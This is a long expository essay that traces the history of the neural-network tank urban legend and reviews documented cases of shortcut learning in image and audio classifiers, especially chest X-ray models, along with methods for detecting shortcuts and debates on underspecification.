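One of them was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on image processing at the time. In an email to Yudkowsky in February 2013, he wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard a speaker explain how "a random net" could learn to detect the tanks in a picture. After the talk, he said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. Perhaps the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

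This is the only first-hand account of anybody proposing the brightness explanation, and it was given fifty years after the event. Fredkin did not name the speaker or give the exact year, and he did not claim that anyone had checked his suggestion. Branwen argues that Fredkin would have heard if it had turned out to be right, because the field was small and he had made the criticism in public. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because armies paid for much of the work in the field and could keep the results secret.

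If the story began as a question from the audience, that would explain why the versions disagree so widely about how the failure was discovered. The question would have supplied the tanks, the sunny and cloudy days and the punchline, but nothing had yet gone wrong, so later tellers would have had to invent the discovery.

### The tank recogniser at Philco

The other witness was Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who recalled an early tank recogniser in the foreword to a 1991 book. In 1962 and 1963, Kanal's group at the electronics company Philco designed a layered network for sorting aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer responded to one patch of the image, and the patches overlapped. Two more layers combined the results into a decision. The group calculated the weights with statistical methods instead of adjusting them step by step.

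According to Kanal, the method worked well enough on tanks that the US Army agency funding the project classified the final reports, although the project had not been secret before. The money promised to the group then went to another group working on an optical method.

Kanal had reason to remember the system kindly, and an army may classify a report for reasons other than success. Still, Branwen found no mention of failure in this account or in the paper that Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Neither mentions the extra round of testing that the usual story includes. The essay cites that paper and a preliminary report from 1962, but not the final reports that the Army classified, which would be the best evidence.

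Branwen thinks that secrecy and the loss of funding kept the Philco group from answering the rumour. But Kanal and Randall still published a paper on automatic image screening, with T. J. Harley, in 1968 (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, edited by Agrawala, 1977). They could have replied in that paper, if they had heard the rumour by then.

### Whether the Philco network could have used brightness

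The Philco group did not give their network raw photographs. They first put each image through an operation called a Laplacian, which compares every pixel with its neighbours, and then reduced the result to two values, black and white. A common form of the Laplacian adds up the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel in the middle:

L = (up + down + left + right) − 4 × middle

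In this example, a pixel just inside the edge of a shadow has a value of 40, on a scale where higher numbers are brighter. Three of its neighbours are also in shadow, at 40, and the fourth is sunlit grass, at 100.

| Picture | Four neighbours | Middle | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 40, 40, 40, 100 | 40 | 220 − 160 = 60 |
| 100 added to every pixel | 140, 140, 140, 200 | 140 | 620 − 560 = 60 |
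| every pixel doubled | 80, 80, 80, 200 | 80 | 440 − 320 = 120 |
| same spot under cloud, with no shadow | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 280 − 280 = 0 |

Adding a constant to the whole picture leaves L unchanged, because the sum gains and loses four times that constant. A network that receives only L therefore cannot detect that one set of photographs is uniformly brighter than the other. The Philco group noted in its 1962 report that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

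Doubling is a different case, and it matters because sunlight acts more like multiplication than addition, since twice as much light on a field means twice as much light from every part of it. Photographic film partly corrects for this because, over much of its range, it responds to ratios of light. Doubling the light therefore shifts all the values by roughly the same amount, and the Laplacian removes the shift. But developing one roll of film for longer than another can change the contrast, which the Laplacian does not remove. The cut-off between black and white then determines whether the difference reaches the network. With a cut-off of 100, the shadow's edge would appear only in the doubled version, while with a cut-off of zero it would appear in both. Branwen finds the 1964 paper's description of this step somewhat opaque.

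Shadows are a bigger problem for the argument. They create edges in the sunny picture that the cloudy one lacks, and a Laplacian picks out edges. The calculation therefore counts against Fredkin's suggestion that the network measured overall brightness, but not against the Dreyfus version, in which the clue is the shadows.

Branwen has a separate argument that also covers shadows. The Philco photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds, and the lighting seems similar throughout. If so, the network could not have used the weather to detect the tanks. But the essay is inconsistent about how much this proves. Its introduction says that the project "could not have run into the issue", while the detailed discussion says only that it is unclear whether the network could have relied on brightness.

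It is also uncertain whether Fredkin's question was about the Philco network. Branwen assumes it was, but a "random net" sounds more like a perceptron, many of which had random connections in their first layer, than a network whose designers laid out the patches and calculated the weights. Fredkin also remembered only two pictures of one field. Branwen points out that the number of images in the 1964 paper fits the story, but among the versions in the essay, Fraser's from 1998 is the first to give a number. Either people passed that number on for 34 years without it appearing in any earlier version in the essay, or two people independently chose the same round number.

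### Minsky's version and other machines of the 1960s

In his 2011 video "Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research", Minsky first describes a perceptron that a friend in Italy had trained to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one lower corner was enough to separate the two sets, because one had single whole notes there and the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had been using that corner.

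Minsky then says that something similar happened with camouflaged tanks at "one of our research institutions". He had seen the chorale scores and spotted the clue himself, but he gives no named institution, date or person for the tank story. The chorale anecdote is therefore much better evidence that perceptrons made this kind of mistake, though it too is a memory from decades later. According to Tom White, Minsky's classes at MIT around 1997 included a version of the tank story in which the results were "classified". That detail would fit Philco, but Minsky may have heard the story from Fredkin, his colleague at MIT for years.

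Branwen thinks no other army project was behind the story, because other projects would have left reports, and some of those would be public by now. That argument has become weaker. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022), which is based on declassified files, describes a secret programme that the CIA's National Photographic Interpretation Center ran from 1963 to 1966. Its aim was to turn the perceptron into a tool for the center's photo interpreters, who could not keep up with the film from spy planes and satellites. A contract document from January 1966 lists four other recognition systems, including a "Tactical Target Recognizer" for the Army and a machine called Minos II for the Army's laboratory at Fort Monmouth. According to the document, all the systems so far had "serious deficiencies" for operational use, but it does not connect these with weather or brightness.

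The word "tank" in such papers can be misleading. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron* (1963) includes a design for a machine to recognise simple objects from the air, such as "buildings, aircraft, ships, and tanks", but a more detailed list shortly afterwards has "storage tanks". Branwen, searching for early research on neural networks and tanks, kept finding papers about vats of chemicals.

Several of these teams also removed brightness before their machines had to recognise anything. The 1963 design compares each point with a square frame of points around it. In the experiments, a point counted as part of an object only if it was lighter or darker than the frame's average by at least two standard deviations, a measure of how much the points in the frame vary. This test reduces an object to a silhouette. Brightening the whole picture by a constant doesn't change the result, and doubling every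 value barely changes it, because the standard deviation doubles as well. Murray (1961), who tested perceptrons for photo interpretation, also worked with simplified images. A report for Fort Monmouth that SRI (2021) has put online includes work on removing the grey tones from aerial photographs and turning objects into solid outlines.

One contractor did publish figures for military tanks. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), another declassified document, describes a learning machine that had to separate tanks from natural terrain and other man-made objects. On pictures not used in training, it got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, and the contractor reported 84.3% overall. These figures are consistent only if about five in six of the test pictures showed tanks, so a machine that always answered "tank" would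 have scored about 83%.

The contractor mentioned no problem with brightness, but suspected "over-training", because the team had trained the machine until it made no errors even on very poor examples. According to the report, companies also seemed to choose test photographs that suited their own devices, "since good results promote any program". As a remedy, it proposes a shared library of pictures with variations in season, surroundings and film quality. People in the business were therefore already familiar by 1966 with the tank story's central worry, that the test pictures made a machine look better than it was.

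### Three explanations

The evidence that the story happened as told is weak. No named person has claimed to have been present at the failed test, no known document describes it, and accounts differ on which photographs were sunny. A similar mistake could certainly have happened. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a real one involving photographs of insects, but this shows only that the tank story is plausible. A classified archive might still hold a report of the failure, but it would then be hard to explain how lecturers and television producers learned about the weather in the photographs.

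The explanation that the story grew out of an unanswered question has better support, because Fredkin remembered asking the question. The rest is Branwen's inference. In this reconstruction, neither Fredkin nor the speakers could tell on the spot whether the objection was correct. Somebody in the audience liked it and passed it on, and as it spread, people began to describe the possible flaw as an actual one. The Philco group was working under secrecy and did not correct the story. Later tellers added the missing parts, such as the failed demonstration, until a complete version reached Dreyfus and spread from there in print.

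Each step is plausible, and people do embellish anecdotes in this way. But no document records any step between the Los Angeles talk and the 1991 television series. Even recollections help little, since the next one dates from 1984 and involves pigeons. There is moderate evidence that the story began as a suggestion, but only weak evidence that Philco's network was its target.

Several incidents may also have merged into one story. A Reddit user remembered US Army tests in the 1980s of missiles meant to recognise tanks. The missiles did well in northern Germany but badly elsewhere, because the system had picked up tank-like features of the trees. The reader who heard the tank story in 1990 also remembered reading about a project that had learned to find trees, because the Russian tanks in its pictures were in forests and the American ones were on open ground. If the story combines these incidents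 with Minsky's rolls of film and Pereira's contractor, the variety of its versions is less surprising.

But all of this is hearsay, and a single story would also end up in many versions after decades of retelling. The 1960s files show enough projects for such a merger, but not that any of them failed in the way the story describes. Fredkin's question could also have been one of several sources that merged. The most likely account is that the story started with a suggestion like Fredkin's and picked up other material later. Philco's final reports, or a record of the meeting in Los Angeles, could still change that conclusion.

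### Whether to keep telling the story

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a useful fiction. Branwen argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and that a myth is not evidence of how common or serious biased datasets are. Branwen suspects that the story exaggerates the problem. It may also make people complacent, because it suggests that neural networks are toys that fail in obvious and funny ways, when modern ones can work well for a long time and then fail in ways nobody understands. The story also draws attention to careless data collection, while Branwen worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, which better data would not fix.

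Branwen recommends real cases instead, including one that does not involve computers. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, but used its own tanks for the training. The dogs then sought out Soviet tanks rather than German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

Many people who teach with the story know it may be false and do not mind. Fraser wrote that its truth "doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem perfectly. In a 2003 technical report on pitch detection, David Gerhard called it probably apocryphal but said it describes a real difficulty. Whitby introduced it as an urban myth. They use the story as a worked example, and a small invented case can serve better than a real one because it has two features and no distracting details.

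Writers who tell the story disagree about what it illustrates. Goodacre and colleagues used it to argue for choosing training examples that vary in every relevant way. Fraser, and Null and Lobur, thought it showed that nobody can understand how a network of more than a few dozen units reaches its answers. Dennis Polis, in a book about God and science, used it to argue that neural networks are mindless, and Dreyfus used it to argue that a network would have to share our common sense. If the experiment were documented, readers could at least check which of these conclusions its results support.

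Branwen's weakest objection is that the story doesn't help researchers who build diagnostic tools, because they need real test cases. But the same essay describes a tool called Picasso, whose makers, Henderson and Rothe, quoted Yudkowsky's version of the story as a motivation in 2017. They took a standard image classifier and covered parts of a photograph of a tank. Covering the treads disrupted the classification, but covering the sky did not. This was a real test of Fredkin's question, but it did not show what a network would learn from photographs in which the weather predicted whether a tank was present, because this classifier had not been trained on such photographs.

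Real cases can turn into legends too. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and he presented it as an example of learning gone wrong. But the researchers had trained the network badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. So a teacher who switches to real examples still has to check them. Telling the tank story as a legend and adding a documented case avoids most of Branwen's objections.

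## Shortcuts documented in real classifiers

The best-documented shortcuts come from chest X-rays. Several hospitals have published large collections of them, so researchers can train a network on X-rays from one hospital and test it on X-rays from another. They usually report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray from the patients with a disease than to one from the patients without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

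### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those institutions, but 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

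In the two training hospitals, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's pictures and 1.2% of the NIH's carried the label "pneumonia". Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and the label was also applied more liberally there. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture gets an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the test pictures with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Because the rule gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of these two shares.

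Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the pictures from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

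None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers ran an experiment. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out pictures from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
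| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the label more accurately, the network did better on held-out pictures and worse on pictures from Indiana. The rise in the held-out scores is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the pictures there showed pneumonia and the scores' margins of error overlap.

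The often-quoted drop from 0.931 to 0.815 exaggerates how much worse the network did in Indiana, mainly because the 0.931 is misleading. Knowing which hospital an image came from is no help when all the images come from the same one, and under those conditions the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore did at least as well in Indiana as it did inside either training hospital. It also did better in Indiana than networks trained on one hospital alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. A buyer who relied on the 0.931 would have received a much weaker system than advertised, though not a useless one.

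Training and using a network in one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Inside Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the pictures.

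### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took all their positive pictures from one source and all their negative ones from another, as the researchers in the tank story did. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a collection of this kind, with 408 positive pictures from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. For comparison they assembled a second collection, in which both kinds came from the Valencia region of Spain.

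Networks trained on either collection were almost perfect on held-out pictures from that collection and much worse on the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The Spanish collection was no safer, although the team had expected it to be. The gap also appeared with simpler models and in a test that counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The result of that test makes it unlikely that the gap arose just because the two collections defined COVID-19 differently.

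They then edited individual pictures. X-rays carry a letter or token that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative picture, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative picture rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the estimate more. The marker mattered much less in the positive picture, where the estimate fell from over 99.9% to just under 99%. In another negative picture, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive pictures. The estimate rose greatly, from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, but the result was still clearly negative.

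DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, which goes a little beyond what they measured. About half of the performance disappeared on new data. Some of the rest may come from clues that both collections share, such as how the patients were positioned, but the researchers did not work out how much.

### Bubbles, a copyright mark and snow

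The closest real counterpart to the tank story is a classifier that Thomas Dietterich's group built to identify 54 kinds of insect from photographs. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by kind, and students photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map, which shows the pixels that most influence the output, revealed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advises randomising the order of the photographs even if you don't know what you are guarding against.

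*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes this account, which is a recollection and gives no accuracy figures. It is still far better evidence than any version of the tank story, because it comes from the person responsible, who found it embarrassing. The essay also mentions a fish-identification competition in which the boat in the picture predicted the kind of fish. One entrant's network solved the task almost immediately and then failed on the competition's validation pictures.

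A case cited nearly as often is the horse classifier that relied on a copyright mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found it when they compared two kinds of classifier on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs. According to the essay, the classifier that used the mark was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. Fisher vector models are an older method in which a simple classifier works from hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. The neural network also had the copyright mark available but relied on the horse itself, although it may have used the sky to recognise aeroplanes.

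A recent controlled experiment with sound shows that networks don't always use a shortcut in their training data. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built five training collections in which one kind of sound always came with a second, irrelevant sound, such as applause with laughter or liquid with women's speech. They tested each network on clips with and without the second sound, using a score that averages accuracy on the target sound and on everything else. Without the speech, the score for liquid fell from 0.85 to 0.58, but the score for dogs did not fall without the ticking clock that had accompanied them in training.

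Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) built the husky and wolf classifier to test LIME, their method for showing which parts of a picture a classifier depends on. They deliberately made the classifier faulty, so that it told the animals apart by the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow as the clue, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. The example is good evidence about how people use explanations, but because the fault was deliberate, it is no evidence that networks go wrong like this when their makers are trying to get them right.

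### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have more recently tested whether larger models, trained on data from many hospitals or on images together with text, still have these problems. A common test case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain through the chest wall, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" already show a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network trained on the NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

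Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same weakness in MedCLIP, a model trained to match X-rays with medical text. They attached 17 small classifiers at different depths of its image-processing part and trained only those. The last classifier reached an AUC of 0.840 on pictures with drains and 0.812 on pictures without, a much smaller gap than the earlier one. The classifiers' confidence changed abruptly in the later layers, as it had in an earlier study where the shortcut was an artificial red square. The researchers take this as a sign that MedCLIP uses drains, though a small, local sign of the disease itself might produce the same pattern.

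The drain labels are a bigger problem. Another network produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues checked five pictures, and three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. According to the labels, 63% of the test patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 46% of those without a collapsed lung. If these figures were right, predicting a collapsed lung from the presence of a drain would give an AUC of only about 0.59, so the shortcut would be of little use. The study doesn't establish how much MedCLIP depends on drains.

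Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested four public models using *RoentMod*, an image generator that adds a disease to an existing X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. They started with X-rays that had no abnormal findings, made six versions of each, each with a different disease added, and ran them all through the models. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. In ElixrB, the predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when some other disease was added. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points.

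Radiologists checked 800 edited pictures. For the six diseases in the final test, the requested disease was present in 89% to 99% of cases. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the pictures for most other diseases, and in 92% of those with added fluid, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart in these pictures was often correct. This doesn't explain why adding fluid in the lungs should change the prediction for a hernia, but the generator may leave traces that people can't see. Every edited version had a disease added. Having the generator also redraw pictures without adding anything would have shown how much of the effect came from the editing itself.

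### How to find a shortcut, and what each method misses

The most obvious way to detect a shortcut is to test the network on data from a new source. This exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 models, but only because their clues stopped working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front, about as well in new hospitals as in old ones. If either is correlated with the disease in both places, the test won't reveal a shortcut based on it.

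Performance can also fall, even severely, for reasons other than a shortcut. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH pictures and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of them, a convolutional network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi (the two comparisons cover different sets of diseases). It probably rose in Hanoi because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. At Stanford, the same network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well, with an AUC above 0.82, but it detected only 0.8% of them, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, because the cut-off score chosen at the NIH did not suit the Stanford pictures.

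Heat maps, also called saliency maps, need no new data. They worked for Dietterich because the bubbles were visible, separate from the insects and present throughout the collection. They are much less useful when a clue is spread over the whole picture, like the hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found, or when people can't see it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan although clinicians generally can't. The researchers therefore compare maps over a whole collection. They train one network to recognise sex and another to recognise the disease from balanced data, then check whether the network under test ranks the regions of the picture more like the first or the second. Similar rankings are still only a correlation, and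 a network may contain information about sex without using it for the diagnosis.

Bolaños and colleagues also summarised explanations over many examples. They cut out the stretches of sound that influenced the network most, had other AI models describe them, and collected the descriptions that recurred. This clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts the networks had learned. The fourth, the wind that accompanied birdsong, appeared only as "continuous sound".

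Chapagai and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of heat maps, which is to warn a doctor that a particular diagnosis is probably wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and asked how well this separated the network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. They compared it with the network's own confidence, meaning how far its score was from the cut-off. For the convolutional network, the AUCs for telling correct findings from false alarms were:

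| Hospital | Heat map concentrated on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the heat map to the confidence measures never improved the detection of errors by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made detection worse. At the NIH, maps that concentrated on the chest accompanied wrong findings slightly more often than correct ones. In Hanoi the pattern was reversed, so a warning system adjusted at the NIH counted the maps in the wrong direction there. A heat map that covers the lungs is therefore poor evidence that the diagnosis is right. This is consistent with Dietterich's experience, because a fault that affects a whole collection can show up in a handful of maps, while a single wrong diagnosis may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

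Editing only one feature gives the most direct evidence that the feature affects the output. The swapped markers are a good example, especially with the random patches as a control. But somebody has to think of the feature first, and the edit may change more than intended, as it did with the enlarged hearts. An edit can also change the output without making the answer wrong, as when the COVID-19 network still classified the positive picture correctly after the swap.

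Finally, one can remove the object of interest and check whether the background alone predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that might label a green hillside without any animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". The rule that sorted X-rays by hospital alone is a version of this test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) applies the idea to COVID-19 image collections with "detectives", classifiers that each check for one irrelevant property. Differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

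A test like this shows that a shortcut is available, not that a given network uses it, as the dogs and clocks illustrate. A negative result applies only to the properties checked and the collection tested. BIMCV, one of the three that passed, also supplied the positive pictures for DeGrave's Spanish collection, but the negative pictures there came from another source, and the networks failed to generalise.

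### Rulers, pen marks and other useful clues

Some features that look irrelevant are informative for a good reason. Dermatologists tend to measure a mole only if it worries them, so rulers appear more often in pictures of skin cancer. According to press coverage that Branwen quotes, a skin cancer classifier by Esteva and colleagues was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture included a ruler. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial classifier on the same growths before and after somebody marked them with a purple pen, as doctors sometimes do. The pen marks raised the estimated probability of cancer.

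Branwen doubts that either case is a real fault. The ruler and the pen mark are both signs of a doctor's concern, which is evidence of cancer, and dermatologists will keep measuring suspicious moles. Neither finding shows that the classifier would do worse in practice.

Whether the classifier would do worse depends on who uses it. If a patient photographs a mole at home, there will be no ruler, and a classifier that has learned to associate rulers with cancer may miss a malignant mole. If a clinic marks every mole, the classifier will rate harmless ones as more suspicious. If dermatologists use it on moles they have already marked, the marks will still help predict cancer and the accuracy will be real, but the classifier will partly be repeating the dermatologists' own judgement. Branwen suggests a field trial in various hospitals, with follow-up to find out which growths were malignant.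 That would settle the question of accuracy, but the trial would also need to compare doctors with and without the classifier to show whether it helps them.

The chest drain is a clearer case because a patient who arrives in the emergency department with a collapsed lung does not have a drain yet, so a network that depends on drains would fail where a diagnosis is most urgent. Zech and colleagues make a related point about portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. A network that treats a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia might generalise well to other hospitals but add little to what doctors already know.

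The results from RoentMod are harder to classify. Seriously ill patients often have several diseases at once. A model that raises all its predictions when it detects one disease may therefore do well on average, but it is less helpful to a doctor who wants to know which disease the patient has.

### Whether the problem is exaggerated

Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates a real problem, partly because examples are lacking. If biased datasets were a common and serious problem, people should be able to name many deployed systems that they made useless. Classifiers also usually keep some of their ability on new data. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a car detector's score fell from 57% to 36% when it moved from one public collection to another, and performance did not fall to near zero for any pair of collections they tried. Branwen adds that engineers are now unlikely to produce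 a plain brightness detector, because they artificially vary the brightness of training pictures, usually start from a network that has already learned from a million varied photographs, and inspect heat maps.

The cases support Branwen on one important point, since none of the X-ray networks did as badly as the tank network in the story, which is no better than chance on new photographs. Even the COVID-19 models, trained on close to the worst possible data, kept an AUC of 0.70 or more.

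The documented cases give less support to the idea that normal practice prevents the problem. Zech and DeGrave both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, and the networks learned shortcuts anyway. Varying the brightness of the training images doesn't stop a network from relying on a letter in the corner. A partial failure can also be more dangerous than a complete one, because somebody would soon notice a pneumonia detector that guessed, but one that is right fairly often, but much less often than its published score suggests, could stay in use for years. Branwen's argument that such problems limit themselves, because each error supplies a new training example, only works if somebody notices the errors.

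The lack of well-known failures in deployed classifiers is weak evidence either way. Such failures may be rare, researchers may catch most of them before deployment, or few people may check a system once it is in use.

These studies don't show how common shortcuts are. Most of the researchers looked for shortcuts where they had reason to expect them, and a network that passes every test makes a less interesting paper. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models, but the team built those models itself, as variations on one design meant to represent dozens of published studies. Zech and colleagues found significantly worse performance at other hospitals in three of five comparisons, but all five involve the same three sets of hospitals. Estimating the frequency would require a random sample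 of classifiers in use, each tested on data in which its most likely shortcuts no longer work. The estimate would still leave out shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

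## The view that a network must share a human background

Radiologists do not diagnose pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and nobody has to tell them to ignore it. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that people agree about what matters because they share a way of life, which networks lack. If they were right, better photographs would have fixed the tank network's mistake about tanks, but the network would have made mistakes about other things.

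### What counts as the same type

Dreyfus and Dreyfus start from the point that a network should treat new cases like earlier ones of the same type, but that the examples do not determine the type. Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem, but the Dreyfuses use the more everyday example of intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. More than one continuation is always possible, yet most people choose the same one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. Experts also tend to agree about a new case, even though they have seen different cases in a different order. Their separate experiences cannot explain this agreement, so it must come from something they have in common.

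The Dreyfuses followed the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that everyday understanding is mostly skill, so they did not think this common background was a list of facts. A child who plays with water and sand for years learns how they behave without having a theory of liquids and solids. What a person notices also depends on their goals, which depend in turn on having a body that needs things and can get hurt, and on customs learned from other people. A network has none of this, so there is no reason to expect it to pick out the same types we do.

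Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already made this argument in 1988, without the tank story. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* contains the passage about types and sequences in almost the same words. It says that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and that to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body. In 1992 they added the tank story, dropped the "perhaps" and included "socialization" in the list.

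The argument therefore does not depend on whether the tank story is true, but the story doesn't justify dropping the "perhaps". One photograph of a tank under cloud would have ruled out the sunshine rule, and a network does not need a body to learn from a photograph. A shared background may well explain why people agree with one another, but that doesn't show that only a shared background could lead a network to the same answers.

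### Networks that agree in training and differ afterwards

The Dreyfuses made a testable prediction that two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. They reasoned that a network has too many adjustable weights for even tens of thousands of training cases to determine them. If no two networks generalise alike, there is little reason to trust any one of them. They added that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on extra test cases.

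D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this problem on a large scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test. Such models may still behave very differently under other conditions.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network in it. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

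β − 1/D

Suppose the case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. This fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. In the first case, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, less than 5%. No one could tell the two cases apart from the early counts alone, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On ImageNet pictures held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

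They also used ObjectNet, a collection of pictures that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and repeated the test with BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more pictures. The last column gives the share of pictures on which two copies of the same network gave different answers.

| Network | Pictures | Wrong answers | Two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24% | 16% |
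| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74% | 51% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 14% | 6% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48% | 25% |

Most of the increase in disagreement, to half the pictures, probably reflects the larger number of errors, so it supports the Dreyfuses' prediction less than it seems to. Networks that are wrong more often have more chances to differ, and in both cases the disagreement grew roughly in proportion to the errors. The copies of ResNet-50 also had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The pixelated pictures are better evidence that the seed matters.

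McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On a held-out test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

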